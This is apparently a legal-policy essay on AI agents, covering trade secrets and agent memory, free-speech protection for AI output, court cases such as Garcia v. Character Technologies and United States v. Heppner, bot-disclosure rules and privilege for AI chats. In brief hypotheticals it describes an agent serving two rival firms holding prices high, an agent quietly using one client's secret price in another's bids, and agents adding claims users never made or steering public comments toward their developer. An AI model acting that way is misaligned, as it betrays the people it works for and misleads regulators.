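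A court could reasonably treat each route differently. A skill file is the closest match to a worker's skill, because a person can read it and remove the prices and customers' names before B gets it. Stored memory should stay with A, and so should weights fine-tuned on A's negotiations, since nobody can reliably show what they contain. Training a general model on A's records makes A's knowledge available to everyone, so the developer should need A's express consent.

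### What is left of the human reasons

*Edwards* protected a man's ability to practise accountancy. An agent barred from working for B loses no income or career. The developer loses a customer, but Californian law protects businesses less than workers. Liu's opinion in *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc.*, a 2020 case between two drug companies, confined the strict rule to promises not to compete after leaving a job or selling a business. Other restraints between businesses are void only if they are unreasonable, which depends on whether they promote or suppress competition. Liu contrasts two older cases. A merchant could agree to buy whiskey from a single distillery in return for being its only seller in California, but a buyer could not tie up a region's lobster supply to gain a monopoly. By the same reasoning, A could probably pay the developer not to serve B if B has other good agents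 to choose from. If the developer has the only good one, the contract looks more like the lobster case and is more likely to be void.

Copying also weakens the comparison between an agent and a worker. A developer can send a skill file to 500 customers in an afternoon, before A has time to respond. The same agent can also bargain for A and B on the same day.

Courts have had to tolerate what people remember because no order can make a person forget, but a judge can order a developer to delete an agent's stored notes. Such notes also change Murphy's distinction between deliberate and accidental memory. A person may remember a price without trying, but an agent's stored memory holds the price because someone designed it to keep such things. A developer could more plausibly claim that the agent retained a fact by accident if training left it in the model's weights.

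Of the reasons for letting workers carry knowledge from one employer to another, the spread of know-how applies best to AI agents. Buyers and sellers benefit when good negotiating methods spread, whether people or AI agents carry them. If ten box makers each discover one useful tactic and their shared developer passes on all ten, every firm gains nine. But a market leader that discovers five of the ten gives away more than it gets, and may stop paying for experiments.

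Pedraza-Fariña's *Spill Your Trade Secrets* argues that courts should protect trade secrets less where technology moves fast, knowledge is scattered among many firms, and a local professional community already shares openly by custom. In those settings, courts should treat more technical knowledge as general, including knowledge of what doesn't work. AI agents may well operate in industries that meet the first two conditions. But engineers who swap advice choose what to reveal and expect something back, whereas an agent's developer could transfer a firm's know-how without the firm noticing. That is a reason to give agents less latitude than engineers.

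### Expertise that stays behind

The reverse problem arises when a human negotiator leaves A and an agent trained on her work stays. The law lets her take her general skill with her, but the question of whether her employer may keep a copy has rarely come up, because until recently employers couldn't make one. Qian and Yu cite reports that Meta records employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI systems, and that Chinese firms have used former employees' chats and documents to build "digital workers" that continue their tasks. They argue that tacit know-how falls largely outside both data protection law, which covers personal data, and intellectual property law, which covers authored works. California's ban on non-competes doesn't help the negotiator much, because the agent doesn't prevent her from working elsewhere but may lower what anyone will pay her.

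Workers may respond by revealing less. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 employed Americans one of two short videos about what AI can do at work. Only one version explained that companies can train AI on records of their employees' work. Among people who had useful information in places such as personal email or their AI prompt history, those who saw that version were about 6% less willing to share any of it with their employer. They were also 10% more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring individual work. These effects are modest, and the study measured only what people said they would do.

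Cullen and colleagues also built a two-period model of the problem. In the first period, workers decide how much knowledge to reveal. In the second, the firm can use an AI system trained on what they revealed, so it needs them less and can pay them less. Workers who foresee this reveal less, which reduces output immediately and makes the AI system worse. In some cases, even the firm would do better if it could promise not to train on their data.

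In the survey, 70% of those who had seen the training video favoured letting each worker sell their own data. According to the model, this could backfire. Suppose two call-centre workers have the same expertise, and recordings of either one would be enough to build an agent worth $10,000 to the firm. If one refuses to sell, the firm can buy from the other, so neither can charge much. If they bargain together, the firm gets nothing without their agreement, so they can demand a share of the $10,000. Cullen and colleagues therefore favour collective ownership, although their model leaves out disagreements within the group. A ban on monitoring would protect the workers' position but give up the gains from AI.

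A worker who changes employers can also lose an agent she has used for years. Crimmins, a privacy manager at the games company Sega, argues in *The enterprise agent portability problem is coming* that such an agent comes to reflect how a professional orders questions, handles uncertainty and documents decisions. A compliance officer who changes jobs keeps her judgment but must rebuild the system that helped her apply it. Crimmins proposes that the organisation keep its data and the professional keep the method. This fits the old distinction between an employer's secrets and a worker's skill, and it is practical when the method is in a readable skill file. It would be much harder with fine-tuned weights, which mix the method with the company's data.

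### Terms against building competing models

The terms of several large AI companies also forbid customers to use a model's outputs to develop competing models. In California, a law firm can't forbid a junior lawyer it trained to open a rival firm with what she learned. An AI developer's business customer has less protection, because under *Ixchel* a court would apply the test of reasonableness instead of the strict ban. No court appears to have decided whether these terms are valid.

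Developers have a fair argument for some version of these terms. A competitor could send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, acquiring much of what the developer spent years building at a small fraction of the cost. If that were always allowed, developers might release less capable models or restrict who can use them. But companies now use AI agents to write much of their software. A term that covered any competing product made with an agent's help could keep a customer out of the AI business, especially if every leading developer used the same term. A court applying *Ixchel* could uphold a ban on bulk copying of answers for training and refuse to enforce the broader term. Developers who claim a reader's freedom to learn from copyrighted books also have weak grounds to object when customers learn from their models in ordinary use.

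### One agent serving two rivals

If A and B use the same agent at the same time, it could keep both firms' prices high as well as leak one firm's secrets to the other. Suppose a supermarket wants 1,000 pallets, and A will go as low as $820 each and B as low as $800. If they compete, B wins at just under $820. An agent with access to both limits could hold both firms at $950 without their managers ever speaking to each other, and the supermarket would pay about $130,000 more.

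Competition law forbids agreements to fix prices, even through a middleman. Liu's opinion recounts a 1932 case in which a court struck down an arrangement by clothes-dyeing businesses to set prices for their industry through an association. It is less clear that two firms have agreed on anything when each merely hires the same agent. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, but the plaintiffs no longer claimed that the software passed confidential data between the hotels. That November, RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed in a proposed settlement with the Justice Department to stop using competitors' non-public data when recommending a rent. It may still train its models on such data once the data is at least a year old.

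The RealPage terms suggest a sensible compromise for negotiating agents. A's current price limit would never reach an agent working for B, but A's old records could help train a general model if A consented. Some know-how would still spread, after a delay that gives A time to profit from it.

### What each rule rewards

A negotiating agent works better if A tells it the lowest price A will accept. Suppose sharing this figure would earn A an extra $50,000 a year, but a leak to B would cost A $400,000 in lost orders. A will share the figure only if it thinks the yearly chance of a leak is below 12.5%. If the developer must pay half the loss, that threshold rises to 25%, and the developer has a reason to keep each customer's memory separate. Without liability or a contract that requires separation, cautious firms will give their agents less information and get worse results.

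Fear of losing a trade secret altogether may be exaggerated. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend noted in April 2025 that no court had held that generative AI had ended a trade secret's protection. But owners must take reasonable steps to keep their information secret, and a company that lets a developer train AI on its price lists without restriction would find it harder to prove that it took them.

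Separate memory protects A from B but can tie A to the developer. If a new agent needed six months to relearn A's business, at a cost of $25,000 in poorer deals, the developer could raise its price by almost that much before A would leave. The memory would then make it hard for a customer to leave, much as a non-compete does for a worker. A right to export stored memory and skill files in a usable form would reduce the problem. Developers may object that the files also reveal their own methods, so the right should cover what the agent learned from A's work but not the instructions the developer supplied to everyone.

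The choice of rule also affects how developers train their models. If developers are liable only when an agent repeats a secret, they will train agents not to repeat secrets, but those agents could still use them. B's agent might open at $815 and never mention A. Courts should look at what an agent bids as well as what it says. This is easier with software than with people, because an expert can run B's agent on the same negotiation with and without the disputed file and compare the prices it offers.

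## Speaking for someone under free-speech law

An agent that negotiates for a box maker mostly writes offers, and rules about offers are ordinary business regulation. But agents also write restaurant reviews, letters to newspapers and comments on proposed laws. An American government that restricts such writing has to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects "the freedom of speech, or of the press".

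The First Amendment limits governments, so a private newspaper can still refuse every letter an agent sends. It also limits private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages for someone's words is using the government's power. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, explains in *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability* that a law aimed at a message must usually serve a compelling interest and restrict as little speech as possible. Few laws meet that test. Incitement, true threats and obscenity get no protection, and people can still sue for defamation.

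Suppose a tenant tells her AI agent, "Complain online about the mould in my building." The agent posts 300 words about the landlord under her name, and 2,000 people read them. If the city orders the post removed, the tenant, the agent's developer, the readers and perhaps even the agent might claim that the order violates their freedom of speech.

### The user who sends the words

The tenant has the simplest claim. People often speak with help, and a senator who reads an aide's speech is still speaking. A government can't get around this by restricting the tools people use to speak. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, made that comparison at a September panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) and called a language model a tool of speech, like a video camera.

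Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, accept that AI programs have no constitutional rights. But they think the programs' output may be protected through the rights of their creators and, probably more importantly, through users' rights to speak and to listen. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, writes that some scholars treat those users' rights as the minimum the First Amendment must cover.

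A user's free-speech claim to an AI's output weakens as the user contributes less to it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* gives a hypothetical in which Stephen Thaler, an inventor who sought copyright for a picture made by his "Creativity Machine", tells the machine to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". The machine picks the targets, writes thousands of attack messages and tests which ones spread. Thaler has contributed an opinion but none of the wording. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) proposes that courts consider evidence such as whether a person's prompts meaningfully shaped the result and whether the system worked independently of human instructions. He thinks today's chatbots still have enough of a human link to support a free-speech claim.

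A simpler test is whether the user adopted the words. If the tenant reads the 300 words and approves them, they are hers, however short her instruction was. If she never reads them, she can still fairly claim the complaint about mould as her own, because she asked for it. But if the agent also accuses the landlord of bribing inspectors, that accusation is hard to call her opinion, although the landlord may well sue her for it.

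### The developer who shaped the model

Developers choose a model's training data, decide what it refuses to discuss and adjust how strongly it disagrees with people. Their best authority for treating these choices as expression is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but the majority reasoned that a company compiling other people's posts under its own standards makes expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that this principle "extends neatly to AI".

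Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but asked in a separate opinion what would happen if a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove hateful posts. If the model itself determines what counts as hateful, perhaps no human with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice. She left the question open, and her opinion doesn't bind other courts.

Her doubt applies even more strongly to the tenant's agent, because a platform that bans hateful posts at least has a view about hate, while the developer of a general-purpose agent has no view about mould in one building. According to Salib (2024), who disagrees with them, Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argue that AI outputs are the programmers' protected speech. It seems more accurate to separate the developer's general policies from the model's particular sentences. A developer that trains its model to criticise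 all political parties equally has made an editorial choice, and a law requiring the model to praise the governor would override it. The developer has a much weaker claim to a sentence about the landlord that nobody at the company chose or read. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center made a similar point at the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel, saying that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it isn't.

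Developers also have a reason not to claim the words as their own. If the landlord's bribery was made up, a company that calls the post its own speech exposes itself to a defamation suit.

### The people who read it

The readers' claim doesn't depend on who wrote the post. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it. The foreign publishers had no clear First Amendment rights, but the people receiving the mail did. Barthold adds that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, even though he is dead and has no rights.

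But listeners' interests don't always prevail in court. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak. The Court accepted that they had an interest in hearing him but let the government refuse him a visa because it had given a legitimate reason. An interest in receiving information is also a weak reason to protect a false accusation of bribery, which is of no use to someone looking for a flat.

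### The agent itself

The argument for giving an AI agent its own right to free speech starts from the First Amendment's wording, which protects speech without specifying who must be speaking. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court protected a bank's spending on a referendum. The Court asked whether the speech was of a kind the amendment protects, not whether a bank has the same rights as a person. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argue that nothing in existing law "rules out" rights for sufficiently complex AI.

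Courts are very unlikely to recognise free-speech rights for AI agents soon. A speaker at an event held by FIRE, a free-speech group, predicted that all nine Supreme Court justices would say machines have no First Amendment rights. *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), one of the few cases about a non-human speaker, involved a couple who charged people to hear their talking cat, Blackie, and objected to paying for a business licence. A federal appeals court refused to consider whether the city had violated the cat's freedom of speech, because Blackie was not a person.

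Corporations are a poor precedent for agents because a corporation can express the views of the people behind it. If the agent's words matter to the tenant or to her readers, their rights already give a court a reason to protect those words. A separate right for the agent would matter only for speech that no human wanted to send or receive, which has the weakest case for protection. Even Salib and Simon Goldstein, who propose giving AI systems some legal rights, concentrate on contracts and property.

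### The case that no one is speaking

Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when a model produces text, "no one thereby communicates", or at least no one with First Amendment rights. He reasons that the model has no rights, that its developer built it to produce almost any text and doesn't know what it will produce next, and that a user who asks a question isn't expressing the answer. He would place AI outputs in categories that get less protection, giving legislators more room to require, for example, that models refuse to help people make biological weapons.

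Lawfare, a website on law and security, compares other arguments for the same conclusion. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy say that machine output lacks "speech certainty", because no human speaker knows the content of the output when the model produces it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison say that models don't intend to communicate.

Salib's argument is strongest for a chatbot answering a question in private. The tenant's case is different because she wants to tell the public about the mould and uses the agent to do it. Her free-speech claim doesn't seem to fail just because she doesn't know the agent's exact words in advance. A radio station that takes live calls doesn't know what its callers will say, and a ban on call-in programmes would still restrict speech.

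If AI text had no protection, an official who disliked a leaflet could claim that a machine wrote it, and the person handing it out might have to prove otherwise. More speech would be open to that challenge as more people used AI to draft what they say.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first court to consider these arguments decided very little. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters. A teenage boy in Florida formed an attachment to a chatbot styled after a queen from *Game of Thrones*. In their last exchange, he asked what would happen if he came home right now, and it replied, "Please do my sweet king." He then killed himself, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google.

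The company asked the court to dismiss the case, comparing its chatbot to older media, such as video games, that courts had protected from similar suits. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, relies on the same line of cases and treats *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 decision that protected violent video games, as a safeguard for new technologies. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, summarises the brief it filed on the other side. The clinic argued that a model's text lacks human intent and expressive purpose, and that a court needed evidence before deciding.

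In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Courthouse News quotes her. They needed to explain how a chatbot resembled a protected medium, not just say that it did. She said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center. Courthouse News therefore overstated the ruling when it reported that she had found that language models are not speech.

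She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, called this position odd because the company was neither the listener nor, apparently, claiming to be the publisher. Conway also allowed claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A missing age check would count as such a defect, but the distinction is harder to apply to the "sweet king" reply, where the alleged danger is in the words.

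Supporters of First Amendment protection for AI criticized the decision. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls the court's conclusion contrary to "law and logic", and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes the analysis as cursory. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, but the case settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may follow Conway's approach or ignore it.

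### The suit over the Florida State shooting

A case against OpenAI may produce a fuller answer. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and one victim's widow sued the company in federal court in 2026. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she alleges that the accused student, who has pleaded not guilty, asked ChatGPT when the area around the student union was busiest. She says OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate.

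OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the widow's suit over the FSU shooting, saying it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 the widow replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. No court appears to have ruled on the First Amendment defence.

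If the suit rested only on ChatGPT's answer about the busiest hours at a student union, OpenAI would have a good free-speech defence, because that is harmless information a campus guide could print. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let murder victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for hired killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. The claim that OpenAI ignored warning signs is different because it concerns what the company did with information it received. A therapist who hears a patient threaten someone is in a similar position, and California has required therapists to act on such threats since the 1970s. Whether ChatGPT had comparable warning is a question of fact.

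### A German court and Google's AI summaries

A court in Munich was more certain about who was speaking. In January 2026 someone searched Google for a German publisher together with the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, a summary shown above the links, confused the publisher with other companies and answered that it was known for dubious business practices. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) notes that the first source the overview cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

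The publisher complained on February 2, and eight days later a search still produced much the same text. On May 28 the regional court, in LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German search engines are normally liable for what they link to only after someone points out an obvious violation, because nobody could use the internet without them. The court refused to extend this protection to the overview for several reasons:

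- The overview stated conclusions in its own words, including some that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Google controlled the algorithm and could check the summary against its sources.
- People can use the internet perfectly well with links alone.
- The publisher couldn't sue the linked websites for something they had never said.

Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered with a rule from newspaper cases, under which a publisher is liable for a front page that makes a false claim by itself, even if a careful reader could have found the truth inside.

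The overview therefore counted as Google's own statement, but Google got less than a speaker's usual protection for it. The court accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of opinion, but gave that freedom less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and expressed no person's conviction. Ordinary attribution would give Google a speaker's full protection along with the liability. The reduced protection probably didn't decide this case, since the opinion rested on false facts and a human critic would have had trouble defending it too. It would matter more if a court applied it to a harsh but accurate summary, because readers would lose criticism that a journalist could lawfully publish.

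Google planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) finds similar reasoning in rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm case may reach Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system says. That goes too far for agents, because the test that LG München I applied depends on whom a reasonable user would see as responsible for the content. Readers of the tenant's post would probably see her, not the developer, as responsible.

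### Ten thousand comments

Before a US federal agency adopts a regulation, it usually has to let the public comment and respond to the significant points. Suppose an agency proposes a food-safety rule, and one man tells his agent to oppose it in as many ways as it can. The agent files 10,000 comments, all worded differently. At three minutes per comment, an official would need 500 hours to read them all.

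If all 10,000 comments carry the man's real name, he has deceived nobody. But the Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution gives people no right to make the government listen. The agency could treat the comments as a single submission and answer any new arguments they contain.

If the agent invents 10,000 names, the comments become false evidence of public opinion. People submitted fake comments in bulk before AI agents existed. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fake. One college student used software to send about 7.7 million of them. No one has a free-speech right to impersonate thousands of people, and knowingly lying to a federal agency can be a crime.

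Suppose 10,000 people each give the same agent a one-line instruction. One of them, a baker, writes, "This rule would cost me too much." The agent turns this into a page citing the relevant parts of the proposal. Campaign groups have long given their members form letters to sign, and the baker's comment is at least as much her own as a signed form letter would be. The agency may group her comment with similar ones, but it shouldn't discard it because software wrote the sentences. A ban on agents would mainly hurt people who write badly or don't write in English, since large companies can hire lawyers to comment.

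Attribution handles both cases if the agency counts people rather than comments, since the first campaign represents one person and the second represents 10,000. A count would still miss two problems with the second campaign. The agent may add claims the user never made, such as that the baker would have to dismiss three employees, and the agency might rely on them. The developer could also steer every comment. If the proposed rule would regulate AI companies, an agent that gave all 10,000 users the same argument in its developer's favour would make one company's view look like a popular movement. An agency could reduce both problems by asking for each user's original instruction along with the finished comment.

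### Rules that bots disclose themselves

A California law in force since 2019 makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Clearly disclosing that the bot is a bot satisfies the law. The law covers online accounts on which few or none of the posts are the work of a person, so it probably wouldn't cover the tenant's post if she read and approved it. It probably wouldn't cover the 10,000 comments either, because they concern a regulation, not an election. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

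In the United States, requiring a bot label raises a First Amendment problem because the government is telling someone what to say. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, but a bot label needn't reveal who the user is. A closer comparison is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), where the Court struck down a rule making professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money reached the charity, but said a state could still require them to disclose that they were professionals. Readers may reasonably respond differently to many messages from bots than to the same number from neighbours, just as donors respond differently to paid fundraisers than to volunteers.

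A label is most useful when no human has reviewed the message. If the tenant had to mark her complaint as AI-written, readers might doubt that the mould exists, although she sees it every day. Exempting messages that a person has approved avoids this and gives users a reason to read what they send. But someone clicking "approve" every two seconds could pass all 10,000 comments in under six hours without reading them, so a rule could presume that an account posting faster than a person can read is a bot.

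### What each rule rewards

A rule that all model output is speech would cover almost everything an agent does, since agents act by producing text, including instructions to a bank to send $5,000. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel whether and how the First Amendment applies when an agent buys the wrong airline tickets. It should not apply, because the purchase expresses no idea to anyone. If it did, developers could challenge spending limits and security rules as censorship.

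Strong protection would also make some safety rules harder to defend in court. A law requiring models to refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous virus regulates the content of their answers, so courts would apply their strictest test. The law might well survive, because preventing an epidemic is a compelling interest, but a developer could delay it for years by suing. A requirement that companies test their models or secure them against theft regulates less speech and should be easier to defend. Legislators who expect courts to protect AI output therefore have a reason to write rules about testing and design, even where a ban on particular answers would be more direct.

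Weak protection is more dangerous with AI than with people. A government that wants to stop a million people from criticising it has to find and punish them, which is slow and visible. If a million people get their information from one model, the government can order its developer to retrain it, and users may never notice what is missing. Barthold imagines a state ordering models not to discuss Gaza or the horrors of slavery. Under Salib's theory, those users would have only lesser protection when they needed a court to stop the order. The users' own rights are a better basis for resisting it. A developer should be able to raise those rights in court, as Conway allowed, because users can't challenge an order they don't know about.

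The law can protect users from censorship and still hold developers liable for defamation. Volokh, who favours broad protection, accepts in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that the existing exceptions to free-speech protection apply to AI output, although courts must still decide whose knowledge counts when the law requires a speaker to be at fault. A developer that defends an answer as its own expression should also be held responsible for it as its own expression. Otherwise, a company could claim to be an editor when a state regulates its model and only a toolmaker when a victim sues.

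Liability can still stop models from giving useful answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns 1 cent each time its model answers a question about a business, and that one answer in 100,000 is false and costs the developer $5,000 in damages. The expected damages are 5 cents an answer, so the developer will train the model to refuse all such questions, including the 99,999 it would have answered without defaming anyone. Now suppose checking each answer against its sources costs 0.2 cents and catches 95% of the false ones. The check and the remaining damages together cost 0.45 cents an answer, so the developer will pay for the check and let the model answer. The Munich court therefore had good reason to ask whether Google could compare its summary with the linked pages. Where no such check exists, it would be safer to make the developer liable only for statements it leaves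 up after a complaint.

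## Keeping communications with an agent confidential in court

The tenant who has her AI agent complain publicly about mould may also tell it privately that she has stopped paying rent and once blocked an air vent. If the landlord sues to evict her, his lawyer can ask the court for those exchanges. If they had been with a lawyer, the landlord couldn't get them.

### What a confidentiality privilege protects

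Courts generally want all the relevant evidence. In a US civil case, each side can demand the other's documents before trial, a process called discovery, and prosecutors can use subpoenas and search warrants. A confidentiality privilege exempts certain conversations. The lawyer-client privilege covers what a client and lawyer tell each other in confidence so that the client can get legal help. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the landlord can still question the tenant under oath about the vent.

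*AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) gives the usual justification for the privilege, which is that clients who speak frankly get better advice and people who understand the law are more likely to obey it. But the privilege also keeps evidence out of court. If the tenant admits only to her lawyer that she caused the damp, the landlord may end up paying for it. Some scholars think less evidence is lost than it seems, because without the privilege she would have kept quiet. The privilege doesn't cover conversations that help someone commit a crime or fraud.

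The Supreme Court recognised a similar privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), after finding that nearly every state already had one and that clinicians considered confidentiality essential to treatment. Therapists, like lawyers, can lose their licences for misconduct.

Work-product protection is a separate rule for material prepared for a lawsuit. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege, since an opponent can often get the material by showing a substantial need for it. But it is harder to lose, which matters when the material is shared with an AI company. Telling an outsider what a lawyer said usually ends the privilege, while work product generally stays protected unless it reaches the opponent or is likely to.

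### Robbins's case against an AI privilege

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an "AI privilege" and wrote that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". The law professor Ira Robbins disagrees. According to Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, recognised privileges share four features, and conversations with AI have none of them:

- **A trusting human relationship.** A chatbot may do some of a lawyer's work, but the law protects relationships, not functions. A calculator can do an accountant's sums, and nobody proposes a calculator privilege.
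- **An enforceable duty of secrecy.** A lawyer who betrays a client can be disbarred. An AI developer makes promises in terms of service that it can change.
- **A protected purpose.** People ask the same chatbot about recipes, symptoms and lawsuits, and courts would struggle to sort billions of exchanges.
- **A public benefit that outweighs the lost evidence.** No study shows that people need a privilege before they will confide in AI.

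Robbins also warns that the privilege would mainly shelter developers, because it would hide what models tell people from the regulators who need to see it. That seems only partly right. The lawyer-client privilege belongs to the client, who can give it up, so a similar rule for AI wouldn't let a developer hide a conversation from a user who is suing the developer. But it would obstruct a regulator who wanted 10,000 users' conversations, because the regulator would need each user's consent.

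Robbins wants statutes instead of a privilege. These would limit how long developers keep sensitive conversations and what else they do with them, and would let judges order disclosure for good reason. They would create the missing duty of secrecy and protect the tenant against advertisers and data leaks, but perhaps not against her landlord's lawyer.

### People without lawyers

Roth and Wexler start from a shortage of legal help. San Francisco's public defenders recently risked jail for contempt rather than take on more cases, and people who face eviction or deportation often have no lawyer. Roth and Wexler argue that courts have misread the existing privilege, and they don't ask for a new one.

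Roth and Wexler rely mainly on *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court extended attorney-client privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs. The helper must be "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the lawyer's advice. Robbins reads *Kovel* as covering only people who assist the lawyer. Roth and Wexler's broader reading is better, because the court saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer sends for and one the client brings along. By that logic, the privilege could cover a defendant who uses a chatbot to turn 200 text messages into a timeline before a 15-minute meeting with an overworked public defender. Asking a chatbot for a second opinion out of curiosity wouldn't qualify, and some courts are strict about what counts as necessary.

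The tenant cannot meet this test, because she has no lawyer for the chatbot to help. Roth and Wexler rely on work product protection for people like her. The federal civil rule covers documents prepared for a lawsuit "by or for" a party, whether or not a lawyer is involved, but only once she expects a lawsuit. If she asks months earlier whether she may lawfully withhold rent, neither protection covers the question, although a richer tenant could ask a lawyer in confidence. Early advice like this does the most to keep people within the law, so it is the best case for a new privilege. Roth and Wexler say federal judges could create one if they did so openly.

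### The rulings of 2026

Nelson Mullins' *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* counts four rulings on discovery and AI in roughly four months. The main decisions differ less than their results suggest:

| Case | Who used the AI tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (Michigan federal court, February) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work product; the court didn't consider lawyer-client privilege |
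| *United States v. Heppner* (New York federal court, February) | A defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | Neither protection |
| *Morgan v. V2X* (Colorado federal court, March) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work product |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy* (Texas Business Court, June) | A company executive who isn't a lawyer | Work product |

Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, learned that he was the target of an investigation and used Claude to write reports on his possible defences. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), Judge Jed Rakoff explained why prosecutors could read them. Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone meant attorney-client privilege did not apply. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to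 train on them and disclose them to others. The judge found it harder to decide whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, since he said he meant to discuss the reports with his lawyers. But they hadn't told him to use Claude. If they had, the judge wrote, Claude might arguably have acted like "a highly trained professional" working for them.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, see the ruling as a threat to the legal help that AI can offer, and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege. Roth and Wexler object to the reliance on the privacy policy, because clients need only take reasonable steps to keep a secret. Even someone fooled by a fake lawyer keeps the privilege if the mistake was reasonable. NDNY FCBA's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling on privilege. Claude did act as an interlocutor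 here, since it gave Heppner new analysis and didn't just store his notes, but an interpreter is also an interlocutor, and *Kovel* protects conversations with interpreters.

Rakoff treated documents as work product only if a lawyer had asked for them or they revealed a lawyer's strategy. He accepted that other people can create work product, although Roth and Wexler accuse him of assuming that only lawyers can. But he thought the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, a point on which courts disagreed long before AI. His view would be hard to defend in a civil case, where the rule expressly covers a party's own papers, but Heppner was a criminal defendant and the FBI had a warrant.

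In *Warner*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti called AI programs "tools, not persons". He reasoned that if uploading text to an AI tool ended work-product protection, almost no modern document would have any, according to Paul Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*. *Morgan* is weaker support than it looks because the defendant had asked only which AI program the plaintiff used, as Roth and Wexler note. In *Tate*, the judge read the executive's ChatGPT conversations privately before ruling, according to Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The judge then ordered the executive to identify every document from the other side that he had given to the tool (Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT*, 2026).

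None of these courts held that lawyer-client privilege covers a conversation with a public chatbot. WLF (2026) lists questions that *Heppner* left open, including what happens when lawyers use AI themselves, when a client uses it on a lawyer's instructions, and when the tool isn't public.

### An agent in the paralegal's place

Suppose the tenant finds a lawyer, who needs someone to read 400 maintenance emails, write to five former tenants and summarise the results. Either a paralegal or an AI agent could do this.

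| Task | Paralegal | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the lawyer's instructions | Privileged | Probably privileged, if the developer must keep them secret |
| Collecting existing emails | The landlord can still demand them | The same |
| Writing to former tenants | They can show the letters to anyone | The same |
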